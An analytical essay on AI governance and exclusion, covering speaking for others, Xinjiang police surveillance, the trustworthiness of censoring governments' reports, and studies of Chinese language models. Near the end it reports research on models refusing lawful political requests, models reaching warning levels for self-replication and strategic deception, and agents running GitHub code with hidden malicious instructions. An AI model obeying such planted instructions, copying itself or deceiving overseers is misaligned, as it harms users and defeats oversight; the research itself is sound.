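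Claims of exclusion appeal to the ideal that people everywhere should take part in decisions about AI, but a remedy for exclusion might undermine that ideal. In Uganda, developers built a chatbot by adapting Qwen-3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to work in a local language. This kind of inclusion is useful because large companies handle many African languages badly. But the Jamestown Foundation cites a finding by the China Media Project, a research group, that the chatbot repeats Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softens criticism of Uganda's own government. A Ugandan who asks it about her government's record may get a less frank answer than she needs to take part in public debate.

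One chatbot is weak evidence, and it doesn't show that anyone in Beijing intended to protect Uganda's leaders. But Stanley's account doesn't require insincerity, and the problem may extend beyond Uganda. The Jamestown Foundation reports that when companies abroad used a DeepSeek model, some tried to remove its bias towards the Chinese Communist Party, not always successfully, and others didn't try.

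Stanley wrote mainly about liberal democracies, so applying his theory to diplomacy means finding a flawed ideology that would hide the contradiction. A plausible candidate is the habit of treating a government as if it were its people. If listeners assume that Uganda has a voice whenever its ministers speak, they may not notice that ordinary Ugandans have gained nothing. The same habit may help American officials who talk about inclusion while signing up customers for American technology.

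Calling something undermining propaganda doesn't prove that people should reject it. Stanley thinks some of it is good. The 1921 Broadway musical *Shuffle Along*, by black writers and performers, attracted white audiences with a racial stereotype and then used new forms of jazz to show them how much the stereotype left out. *Propaganda about Propaganda* (2017) accepts that propaganda need not be false or misleading, but argues that Stanley's definitions are contradictory and his theory is both too broad and too narrow.

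Even so, the objection defeats the strictest form of the view, that listeners should ignore who is speaking. Li's sentence about concentration is true, but it could leave the impression that China is an outsider to AI power. To correct that impression, a listener has to ask what Li left out, and knowing his government's interests helps the listener decide where to look. Similarly, a customer who knows that the mechanic earns money from brakes has a reason to ask about the other seven pads, though she should still replace the worn one.

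Another worry is that agreeing with a claim rewards the government making it. If Western officials say publicly that Li has a point, Chinese diplomats will probably quote them. But refusing to discuss the issue can help China too. War on the Rocks, an American security publication, argues that Beijing stands to gain diplomatic influence and a better reputation even if its work on AI governance is mostly for show, and that Washington should help shape international rules rather than stand aside.

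A government can avoid much of this difficulty by accepting the factual claim but refusing the proposed remedy. ASPI describes a precedent, though to make a different point. China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in outer space in 2008 and revised it in 2014, but few countries supported it, and even some that wanted binding rules did not. Similarly, a government could agree with Li about concentration and help to pay for computing centres in Africa, but decline to join WAICO. An African government could accept China's weather-warning system but test any Chinese chatbot before putting it in schools.

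This works less well for a government that has no alternative to offer. If a European diplomat tells Lesotho that its complaint is fair and China's remedy is dangerous, but that no other help is coming, Lesotho may reasonably take China's offer.

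## The view that excluded people should be heard directly

If Lesotho's ministers accept an AI system from China, Lesotho's nurses, teachers and shepherds will live with the results, whether or not the ministers asked them. Some people therefore argue that governments are often the wrong parties to complain about exclusion, and that international bodies should hear directly from the people AI affects. The argument is strongest where a government causes the harm itself. The Chinese government, for example, officially represents the Uyghurs of Xinjiang at the UN, and its police run the system that watches them.

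### Alcoff and Dotson on speaking for others

In 1989 Manuel Noriega, the military ruler of Panama, annulled an election. President George H. W. Bush announced that the Panamanian people wanted Noriega out, and later invaded the country. The Panamanian-American philosopher Linda Alcoff (1991) uses this as an example in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*. Bush may have been right about what most Panamanians thought of Noriega. But Panamanians hadn't appointed him to speak for them, and they had no way to correct him if he wrongly assumed that because they wanted democracy, they also wanted an invasion.

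Alcoff gives two reasons to be suspicious of speaking for others. A speaker's social position affects what her words mean and whether listeners believe her. Privileged people who speak for less privileged people have also often made things worse for them, even with good intentions. Elections solve only part of the problem, because a representative still has to interpret what her constituents want. A Ghanaian minister has far more authority to speak for Ghanaians than Ma Zhaoxu has, but she may know little about what Ga fishermen find offensive in a picture.

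Alcoff doesn't conclude that people should speak only for themselves. Her university once invited a well-known theorist to lecture on the political problems of postmodernism. He said that as a white man he couldn't speak for feminist and postcolonial perspectives, and lectured on architecture instead. She thinks this kind of retreat leaves dominant opinions unchallenged, and that people sometimes choose it to avoid criticism.

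She contrasts him with Rigoberta Menchú, a Quiché activist who told foreign audiences about the Guatemalan army's massacres and claimed to speak for all the country's poor. Menchú learned Spanish so that the Quiché would no longer depend on interpreters, some of whom took money from landowners or the government to mistranslate what they said. Direct testimony still needs to be checked, since the anthropologist David Stoll later disputed parts of Menchú's story, including whether she had witnessed some of the events. He did not dispute that the army had committed massacres.

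Alcoff prefers speaking *with* people to speaking for them, and offers guidelines for when speaking for them is unavoidable. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Privilege and Speaking for Others* (2014), a set of lecture notes, lists four: speakers should examine why they want to speak, how their position shapes what they say, to whom they are accountable, and what effects their words are likely to have. Ma's speech in New York does poorly on accountability, since neither Zambians nor Chinese citizens can vote him out, but it might do well on effects if it helped Zambia gain a seat.

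Another American philosopher, Kristie Dotson, studies how listeners silence people who are trying to testify. In *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011), she traces this to "pernicious ignorance", a predictable gap in listeners' understanding that harms the speaker. An interview with her in The Feminist Wire quotes her definitions of two forms of silencing. In testimonial quieting, an audience fails to identify a speaker as a knower. In testimonial smothering, the speaker limits her testimony to what she thinks the audience is competent to hear. Warman (2021), in *Testimonial smothering and domestic violence disclosure in clinical contexts*, adds that the speaker has grounds for doing so, because misunderstanding would probably have serious consequences and the audience has already shown that it handles such testimony badly.

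A Uyghur woman in exile might leave her husband's religious life out of her account of his arrest because she expects a European audience to hear "devout Muslim" as "possible terrorist". A better-informed audience would help her. Her sister in Xinjiang says nothing on the telephone because the police may be listening. The sister would stay silent however well her listener understood her, and she needs protection from the police.

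### Táíwò on who is already in the room

Letting someone from an excluded group speak may not help the rest of the group. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò describes a phone call with Helen, a freelance journalist who had dropped a story about a poor community because she wasn't black. She offered him her notes. Táíwò is black, but he was a university professor and had not grown up in a community like the one in the story. He writes that if he had, the call probably wouldn't have happened.

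Táíwò argues that social advantages help determine who gets into influential settings. His parents entered the United States under a law that favoured skilled workers, which helps explain his education and therefore his job. He compares about 112,000 Nigerian-Americans who hold advanced degrees with 82 million Nigerians who live on less than a dollar a day. Conference organisers looking for a Nigerian view of AI would be much more likely to invite someone from the first group. If the other guests then deferred to her on everything about Nigeria, they would encourage what Táíwò calls elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members control its political agenda and resources. She might still know more than anyone else present, and Táíwò accepts that deferring to her is often better than what came before.

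Elite capture is a problem for exclusion claims by governments, since ministers are usually among the most advantaged people in their countries. It's also a problem for the proposal to hear from civil society instead, because the activists who reach Geneva probably speak good English, have passports and know how to apply for grants.

Táíwò would rather build new institutions than argue about who speaks in the existing ones. In 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, changed its water supply, and residents soon complained that the water was discoloured and smelled bad. The state's environmental agency insisted it was safe and published lead figures that left out two contaminated samples. Residents worked with scientists who had laboratories, handed out sampling kits to their neighbours and proved the agency wrong. Because the residents had test results, nobody had to defer to them, but getting the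 pipes replaced took years of further campaigning.

### The police app in Xinjiang

Researchers and former residents of Xinjiang, in western China, worked together in a similar way to expose police surveillance there. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch, a campaign group in New York, obtained a phone app that connects officials in the region to a central surveillance system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, took the app apart to see how it worked, and Human Rights Watch published the results in 2019.

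According to Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, officials use the app to record personal details such as people's blood type and the colour of their car, report anything suspicious, and investigate people the central system flags. The app lists 36 types of person for special attention and 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. Using more electricity than normal, or a phone registered to another person, can lead to an official investigation. The police sent some of the people the system flagged to "political education" camps.

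It is less clear how much of this was artificial intelligence. The app can match a face to an identity photograph, and some cameras that feed the central system can recognise faces. But Human Rights Watch found that much of the system seemed to follow simple rules, such as investigating any driver who is not the car's registered owner. The researchers had no password, so they couldn't log in or examine the central system. Their evidence shows what instructions the November 2017 version of the app gave officials, but not how many people were sent to the camps because of it.

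Former residents described things the code could not show. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Nurmuhemmet said police stopped his car, plugged his iPhone into a device and returned it five minutes later. He said people were afraid because they didn't know which apps or web pages counted as unlawful. Residents had also been puzzled when officials visiting their homes asked whether they owned exercise equipment. The code helped explain the question, as the officials were apparently filling in forms.

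The UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2022) interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge of Xinjiang for its assessment of the region, published on 31 August 2022. Of these, 23 were Uyghur and 16 Kazakh. Twenty-six said they had been detainees or had worked in detention facilities there. More than a third had never given an interview before, or had chosen not to make their experiences public. The office checked each account against other sources and did not base any finding on a leaked document alone.

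OHCHR concluded that the surveillance could automatically flag behaviour such as downloading Islamic texts or contacting people abroad, which might lead to detention. Its assessment isn't fully independent of Human Rights Watch's earlier work on the app, which it cites, but it also draws on leaked police files and OHCHR's own interviews. OHCHR found that the mass detentions might amount to crimes against humanity, though it could not establish the full extent of abuse inside the facilities.

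The interviews also show why so few people testify. Two-thirds of the witnesses reported intimidation or reprisals, often threatening telephone calls. Some former detainees had signed a promise of silence before their release. One said that anyone who refused would be detained longer and their whole family would be punished. OHCHR found this pattern generally credible and said it restricted the flow of information from Xinjiang.

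### China's response and the vote in Geneva

China's foreign ministry called the assessment "illegal, null and void", according to the USC US-China Institute's *China's response to UN report on human rights in Xinjiang* (2022). A Chinese spokesperson also used the language of exclusion, saying that Western forces had turned the office into an accomplice "to contain developing countries", as Zhang reported for China Daily in *UN's Xinjiang report 'coercive diplomacy'* (2022). The witnesses came from one of China's poorest regions, so the spokesperson used an argument about fairness to developing countries as a reason to ignore people from one.

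CGTN (2022) reported that China's mission in Geneva objected that the office had presumed guilt and ignored information from the Chinese government. The second charge is wrong, because the office examined Chinese laws, statistics, court decisions and white papers, as well as submissions from institutes in Xinjiang. In March 2021 it asked China for specific data and got no formal response. It also published China's reply as an annex, at China's request.

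Michelle Bachelet, who then headed the office, had visited Xinjiang in May 2022. Amnesty International UK (2022) reports that she admitted that officials accompanied her throughout and that she could not speak to detained Uyghurs or their families. Diplomats can meet a government's representatives for days without hearing from anyone it has detained.

China's own figures partly support the witnesses. Exiles looking for relatives use a public list called the Xinjiang Victims Database. According to OHCHR, the Chinese authorities said in April 2021 that they had checked 12,050 of its entries and that 1,342 were invented. Of the 10,708 people they confirmed as real, they said 6,962 were "living a normal life", 3,244 (about three in ten) had criminal convictions, 238 had died and 264 were abroad. The government released neither their names nor the court decisions, so families still couldn't find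 out which group a relative belonged to.

On 6 October 2022, the Human Rights Council voted 19–17 against debating this assessment. The motion would only have put a discussion on the agenda for the following March, without condemning China or calling for an investigation. Even so, it became only the second motion the Council had rejected in 16 years, according to The New Arab's *UN body rejects debate on China's human rights record* (2022).

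GMA News' *UN Human Rights Council rejects holding Xinjiang debate* (2022) lists the countries that voted against the debate, including Muslim-majority Indonesia, Pakistan and Qatar, as well as Cuba, Namibia and Nepal. Somalia was the only African state to vote in favour. China could fairly say that most developing countries on the Council had refused to support a Western motion. But Argentina, India and Mexico abstained, and the motion would have passed if two opponents had changed sides.

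The result is weak evidence of whether these governments believed the witnesses. DW reported that a Western diplomat had told the Associated Press the vote was a "genuinely difficult call" for some because of their economic ties with China. Both sides had lobbied hard. Interests probably affected some votes in favour too. Honduras, Paraguay and the Marshall Islands, which supported the debate, had less to lose because they recognised Taiwan instead of Beijing at the time.

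Ten of the nineteen opponents, including China, were on WAICO's list of members by August 2026, and none of the seventeen supporters were. Trade and geography may explain both the votes and the memberships. The vote is evidence of solidarity among governments, or at least of caution about offending China. Nobody had asked people in Senegal or Indonesia whether they felt solidarity with Beijing or with the Uyghurs.

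Uyghurs had no vote either, and could not propose a debate. Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Despite States' failure, Uyghurs and rights groups won't give up efforts* (2022), a joint statement by Uyghur and human rights groups issued that day, accused the opponents of betraying the Council's principles. The groups had depended on Britain, the United States and eight other Western governments to bring the motion, which made it easier for China to dismiss it as a Western attack.

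### How civil society gets into UN and AI bodies

Non-governmental organisations need consultative status to speak at the Human Rights Council. They apply to a UN committee of 19 states, whose members for 2023 to 2026 include China, Cuba, India and the United States. Any member can delay an application by asking another question. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited 15 years while India sent it more than 100 questions. The committee's parent body, the Economic and Social Council, overrode the delay in December 2022.

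Official status at the UN does not guarantee safety or even entry. In April 2017 UN security guards removed Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur exile leader, from a forum on indigenous peoples in New York, although he was accredited. The Chinese activist Cao Shunli had campaigned for citizens to contribute to China's human rights review at the UN. Police detained her at Beijing airport in September 2013 on her way to Geneva, and she died in March 2014 after months in custody without adequate medical care. When NGOs tried to hold a minute's silence for her at the Human Rights Council, China objected and the Council's president stopped it.

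Governments can also fill the seats meant for their critics with groups close to them. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported in 2025 that 59 of the 106 NGOs with consultative status from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan had close ties to the Chinese government or the Communist Party. A group with such ties may do useful work on health or farming, and its members may sincerely support the government. But when the group praises Chinese policy in Xinjiang, delegates can't tell whether its members would be free to disagree.

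The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is formally more open. The General Assembly's resolution describes it as involving governments and "all relevant stakeholders", which can include companies, researchers and civil society. The Dialogue covers non-military AI, so police surveillance is within its scope. But the resolution leaves it to governments to agree on common priorities, taking other contributions into account. Attending in person is also hard. The 2027 session is in New York, and in June 2025 the United States suspended entry for most visitors from twelve countries, including Sudan and Somalia. If such restrictions remain, Sudanese ministers will find it easier to attend than their critics in Sudan will.

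WAICO gives votes only to its member states, not to the companies and individuals who may donate to it. The members could invite outside groups as observers, as many international organisations do. A Kenyan digital rights group would then need an invitation from a Council in which China, Russia and Belarus all have a say.

### Who chooses the representatives, and who pays them

A critic of hearing excluded people directly can reasonably ask who would choose the speakers. Groups often have spokespeople whom nobody elected. *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others*, from the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, introduces Salkin's 2024 book on this practice, which the book calls informal political representation. The philosophers Townsend and Lupin observe that a person can gain authority to speak for a group by taking on the role without anyone objecting.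 They add that outsiders sometimes treat a person as a spokesperson even when she and the group both deny that she is one.

In Xinjiang, as in Arvenia with its closed newspapers, an official delegate doesn't speak for the people just because they are silent. But people in Xinjiang can't safely endorse or correct exile groups, so exiles are better regarded as witnesses to what they saw than as representatives of everyone who stayed. The 40 people OHCHR interviewed could describe their own detention without a mandate to speak for others.

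Choosing people by lottery avoids some of these difficulties. In 2021 organisers of a Global Assembly on the climate crisis selected 100 people from around the world this way. A similar assembly on AI might include a shepherd from Lesotho who would never have applied for a fellowship. A lottery would work badly in Xinjiang, where the authorities could identify anyone selected and question their family.

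Money can skew representation even where people are free to speak. The National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds, has long supported the Uyghur Human Rights Project, and Chinese officials cite such grants to dismiss exile groups as American instruments. Funding is a fair reason to check a group's claims and to ask which abuses its donors would prefer it to ignore. An American grant might make it easier to study Chinese cameras than American ones, but it doesn't change evidence such as the code in the police app. Requiring every group to disclose its donors would let listeners judge the influence of funding for themselves, though some governments use disclosure laws to harass critics, as Russia does with its law on "foreign agents".

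Another objection is that only states can make and enforce treaties. This is largely true, but other people can help to shape them. The campaign for the 1997 treaty against landmines, which included survivors, took part in the negotiations as an observer, and governments then signed and carried out the treaty. China, Russia and the United States never joined, so survivors' testimony was evidently not enough to make powerful states accept a rule they did not want.

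### Independent seats and protected submissions

An AI body could reserve seats for people who do not answer to governments. The International Labour Organization has done something like this since 1919. Each country sends four delegates, two from the government, one from employers and one from workers, and each votes separately. If WAICO worked this way, a Kenyan workers' delegate could vote against Kenya's own ministry. But a reserved seat does little for workers who can't form their own union. China's workers' delegate comes from the only trade union federation the country allows, which the Communist Party controls.

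The Arctic Council gives six indigenous organisations a right to full consultation, but only its eight member states make decisions. In November 2012 Russia's justice ministry suspended the organisation that represents Russia's northern peoples. The organisation reopened the following year under a new president who sat in parliament for the ruling party. An AI body that reserved seats for excluded people would need to protect those seats from similar government interference, perhaps by letting an independent panel fill them and by allowing exiles to serve. Many governments would refuse to join a body with such rules, but a weaker version they accepted might still help people in Brazil or Ghana, where independent groups can operate.

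Protected submissions would better serve people who can't safely appear in public. A witness would send evidence confidentially to trained staff, who would confirm her identity, compare her account with other sources and publish what they found without naming her. OHCHR's work on Xinjiang is a good model, since the office held most of its interviews remotely and kept witnesses' names private. But the accused government can't question an anonymous witness, and readers can't check her history. The staff can partly make up for this by publishing their methods and inviting the government to respond, as OHCHR did.

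An advantage of evidence about AI is that other experts can examine it, whether it is a copy of an app or the screenshots that Human Rights Watch published, without knowing who supplied it. The UN's scientific panel could use such material in its annual reports if the UN gave the panel staff to test software and protect sources. Without those staff, witnesses would take a great risk to send files that the panel could not examine.

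## Whether censorship makes a government's reports on AI less reliable

Even with protected witnesses, the UN's scientific panel will probably learn about most AI accidents from governments, and it will have to decide how much to believe them. Governments that punish people for reporting bad news have misled others in earlier emergencies. On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates in a private chat group that patients had an illness resembling SARS. Four days later, the police made him sign a statement that his warning was false. City health officials kept saying they had no clear evidence that the disease spread from person to person, and China did not confirm that it did until 20 January.

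### How bad news gets lost

Suppose an AI system in a hospital in Chengdu recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, and a nurse notices. If she expects to be reprimanded for speaking up, as Li was, she may correct the dose and tell nobody. Even an honest health minister then can't report the fault, because the ministry doesn't know about it.

Even when a citizen complains, officials may stop the complaint before it reaches the capital. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, studied emails leaked from the Communist Party's propaganda department in one prefecture in south central China. Between 2012 and 2014, the department wrote 643 reports covering 3,423 online complaints, sending some reports to the province and keeping others to itself. It was more likely to pass on complaints about pollution or schools than complaints accusing the prefecture's own government of embezzlement or violence.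 It also tended to hold back accusations against counties with workplace or birthplace ties to the prefecture's leaders, and was more willing to pass on accusations against other counties.

The department mostly omitted information instead of falsifying it, so a provincial official could read only accurate reports and still get the wrong picture. This evidence comes from one prefecture more than ten years ago, but officials have a similar motive to withhold information wherever their careers depend on pleasing their superiors. A complaint about a private company's chatbot might reach Beijing while one about a mayor's facial-recognition contract did not.

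Outsiders can sometimes fill gaps in a government's reports. A foreign researcher who doubts a German ministry's account can talk to doctors, read court files and see what journalists have found. But where censors order ten newspapers to repeat a ministry's statement, the newspapers give her no independent evidence that it is true.

Governments that censor still have reasons to want accurate information for themselves. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) summarises research suggesting that authoritarian rulers tolerate some criticism because it alerts them early to failures and grievances. China's health ministry might therefore keep an accurate file on the Chengdu hospital but publish nothing. That would be better for the hospital's patients than if the ministry knew nothing, but it wouldn't help a nurse in Nairobi whose hospital has bought the same system.

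### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, an open government and a censoring one each investigate 1,000 suspicious AI failures, 20 percent of which caused serious harm. The open government is sometimes careless or dishonest, so it reports "no harm" in 30 percent of the harmful cases. It reports the same in 95 percent of the harmless ones. The censoring government reports "no harm" in 80 percent of the harmful cases and 99.5 percent of the harmless ones.

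| | Open government | Censoring government |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases reported as "no harm" | 60 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Harmless cases reported as "no harm" | 760 of 800 | 796 of 800 |
| **Chance of harm after "no harm"** | 60 of 820, about 7% | 160 of 956, about 17% |
| Harmful cases reported as harmful | 140 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Harmless cases reported as harmful | 40 of 800 | 4 of 800 |
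| **Chance of harm after an admission** | 140 of 180, about 78% | 40 of 44, about 91% |

The percentages follow from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(harm | report) = P(report | harm) × P(harm) ÷ P(report)

For the censoring government's denial, this gives 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.995 × 0.8) = 0.16 ÷ 0.956, or about 0.17.

For a listener who knows only the 20 percent starting figure, the censoring government's denial barely lowers the probability of harm, because that government denies harm in nearly every case, whether or not there was any. The open government's denial lowers it to 7 percent, because that government usually admits harm when there is some.

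An admission of harm, however, is stronger evidence when it comes from the censoring government. That government is 40 times as likely to admit harm in a harmful case as in a harmless one (20 percent against 0.5 percent). The open government is only 14 times as likely, because it sometimes raises false alarms. An official who expects punishment for bad news will seldom report any unless the evidence is overwhelming or the story is already public.

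The censoring government's reports are still much less useful overall. Its rare admissions are more believable, but it hides 160 harmful cases, compared with 60 for the open government.

The censoring government's denial is weak evidence of safety, because it slightly lowers the listener's estimate of the chance of harm, from 20 percent to 17 percent. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the denial as a confession.

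The 91 percent figure also depends on the government gaining nothing by admitting harm. If it wanted to discredit a foreign supplier, it might report harm in 5 percent of the harmless cases. The chance that harm had actually occurred when the government reported it would then be only 50 percent. A Chinese ministry's announcement that an American chatbot had injured a patient would therefore deserve less trust than an admission that a Chinese one had, and the same goes for American announcements about Chinese chatbots.

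A free press widens the gap in how far reports from the two countries can be trusted. Suppose a newspaper in the open country investigates separately, makes mistakes as often as the government but independently of it, and also finds no harm. The chance of harm falls from 7 percent to between 2 and 3 percent. In the censoring country, where the newspaper has to print the ministry's version, the chance stays at 17 percent.

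None of this applies to claims that listeners can check for themselves, such as the claim that Lesotho has no seat on a committee.

### What Chinese language models refuse to discuss

The real rates of AI accidents are unknown, but researchers have measured how often Chinese language models avoid political subjects, which is related. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, mostly in 100 separate conversations each. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had suppressed on social media.

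When Pan and Xu asked their questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer about 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models, from the GPT and Llama families, refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were false. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, the Charter 08 dissident, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

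Pan and Xu considered whether the Chinese models refused more often only because they were weaker or trained on different text. Both Chinese and American models refused somewhat more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between the two groups of models. The gap between the groups also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, such as those about Deng Xiaoping or the domestic violence law. That pattern fits government censorship better than general weakness. But the study is observational, so it can't show that regulation caused the refusals.

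In September 2026, Liu and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled test. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Four large Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the English requests about China, 24.0 percent of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those about an invented place. The corresponding figures for four American models were 22.9 percent, 0 percent and 0.3 percent. In one pair of requests, the Chinese model Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to help with the same petition in China and pointed the user to official channels.

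The Chinese models refused 59.7 percent of requests that involved organising people and 32.6 percent of those that did not, such as requests to help express an opinion. The difference remained when the activity supported the government. The models also refused 42 percent of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone.

The comparison between countries was less conclusive. Liu and colleagues estimated that the Chinese models' extra reluctance was 18.4 percentage points greater for political requests than for other harmful ones, but with only eight models the difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the evidence comes from how each model treated matching requests. The difference between requests about China and requests about other countries was much smaller when the requests were in Chinese. The models also deflected in 23 percent of their Chinese answers and 2 percent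 of their English ones, for example by recommending official channels instead of giving the help requested. A test that counted only open refusals would miss these answers.

CAISI, a testing centre in the US Commerce Department, also found differences between languages. It reported in December 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 percent in English. CAISI compared Kimi with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Qwen and DeepSeek models, and found it about as censored in Chinese as the most censored DeepSeek version. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) describes an earlier CAISI test in which DeepSeek models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did. The US government has an interest in these results because it is promoting exports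 of American AI, but they agree with those of the university researchers.

The pattern also appears outside China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models on questions about political figures and found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often when asked in Russian. Some refusals in the study may have been honest statements that the model didn't recognise a name.

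Chinese censorship may also affect models made elsewhere, because developers train them on internet text that includes Chinese state media. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of this censorship in every model it evaluated. Fortune (2026), reporting on a study in *Nature*, says there is no evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated the big American companies' models. An official in Nairobi who used an American chatbot to research AI accidents in China might still get an answer with some of the same gaps.

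### How far the refusals bear on AI risk

None of these studies tested whether a government reports AI accidents honestly. They measured the responses of companies' products, mostly on politics. Pan and Xu publish all 145 of their questions, and none is about an AI accident or a dangerous capability. The closest are about China's social credit system and the state's use of "big data" for surveillance. Another is about protests in 2011 over the environment ministry's unreliable radiation figures. It is more relevant than most because it concerns official data on a hazard, but it is also about a protest.

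One study gives some reason to think that technology as such is a safe subject. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics that censors had suppressed in China, and on 20 ordinary topics for comparison, then compared the model's written reasoning with its final answer. The model produced neither reasoning nor an answer on 12 topics. On another 72, about 11 percent, the reasoning used key words from the question but the answer contained none of them. Questions about law enforcement, politics and history had the highest rates of this omission.

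The researchers detected no censorship on the 22 technology and science topics or on the ordinary topic "artificial intelligence". But their test looked for missing key words, so it could miss an answer that mentions a faulty chip but leaves out who approved it. Qiu and colleagues also found that the model's answers tended to omit references to transparency and government accountability. COVID-19 and public health made up the largest group of censored topics, 103 of 646, so Chinese censors have treated a technical danger as sensitive when it reflected badly on officials.

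Sarah Cook, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, describes a test closer to technology risk, in which Estonia's foreign intelligence service asked DeepSeek whether Chinese technology was safe. The model gave polished assurances and left out documented cases of hacking and espionage by groups based in China. The test concerned security rather than accidents, and Estonia's intelligence service is not neutral about China, but this sort of omission would matter in a risk report.

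The refusals could also mean that officials see fewer complaints. For example, parents in Chengdu might ask a chatbot to help them petition the city about a faulty AI tutor at their children's school. Based on Liu and colleagues' results, a Chinese model would be much less likely to help them than to help parents in Toronto with the same petition.

Together, the studies are reasonable evidence that political controls affect Chinese AI products, but weak evidence about what a Chinese ministry would say if one of those products hurt someone. They suggest that the ministry's account would omit the most for accidents involving the police, a local official or an angry crowd. A report on police surveillance in Xinjiang would deserve much more suspicion than one on a translation program's error rate.

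### Chinese research on frontier AI risk

Chinese researchers publish a good deal of bad news about AI, so China does not suppress all of it. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested recent Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and attempts to copy themselves. The government-backed laboratory found that no model crossed its "red lines" for unacceptable risk, but some reasoning models reached its "yellow" warning zone for self-replication and for strategic deception.

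The February 2026 edition, by Dongrui Liu, Yi Yu and colleagues (2026), is more striking because it names Chinese models that did badly. In one experiment, AI agents looked for useful programs on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and some of the programs contained hidden malicious instructions. All the models used the dangerous code more than 80 percent of the time. The researchers then added a written security reminder and ran the test again.

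| Model | Developer's country | Used the dangerous code before the reminder | After the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | United States | 95.0% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 86.2% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 83.7% | 20.8% |
| Grok-4 | United States | 94.4% | 70.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 93.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-max | China | 94.1% | 64.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | China | 82.1% | 65.5% |
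| Doubao-seed-1-8 | China | 88.4% | 83.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | China | 88.2% | 86.8% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | China | 89.0% | 89.2% |

The reminder worked well for three of the four American models and for none of the Chinese ones. A laboratory that wanted only to flatter Chinese companies would not have published this result. Other Chinese institutions also do such work. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents frontier-risk tests from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

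Companies have published warnings too. Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, worked with the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI on *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the risks of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The guide warns that users can remove such a model's safeguards, that its developer can't see what they do with it, and that nobody can recall it after release. Z.AI helped describe these dangers even though the Chinese government is proud of the country's open models and presents them as a gift to poorer countries.

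Open weights also weaken the effect of censorship, because outsiders can test the model. Tse and colleagues list this among the benefits of openness, since independent researchers can check a developer's claims against a model's behaviour. A laboratory in Nairobi could repeat much of the GitHub experiment without asking anyone in Shanghai. But it couldn't find out what happened on a ward in Chengdu by testing the model, because the model doesn't contain the hospital's records.

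These publications all describe what models can do in tests or what might go wrong, and none accuses an official of causing or hiding an actual injury. The propaganda department that Pan and Chen studied made a similar distinction when it passed on complaints about pollution more readily than complaints about its own leaders. So the Chinese research is good evidence that Beijing doesn't hide everything about AI risk, but it doesn't show that Beijing would be open about a fatal accident.

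Readers also should not apply the invented 91 percent to these papers, because they come from scientists, who may gain in reputation by finding risks, and not from a ministry that is reluctant to admit anything. The papers' methods and results deserve the same examination as anyone else's. Discounting the work of Dongrui Liu and colleagues because they are based in Shanghai, without examining it, would come close to what Fricker calls testimonial injustice.

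### Withholding by democracies

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform with AI tools that helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Several news organisations, citing US officials, have reported that the United States was involved in the strike, and have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

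By 26 November, almost nine months later, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the Pentagon began investigating in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. It also cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Without the findings, outsiders can't say how much the AI contributed. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military that doesn't assess the effects of its AI tools can't know whether they make things better or worse.

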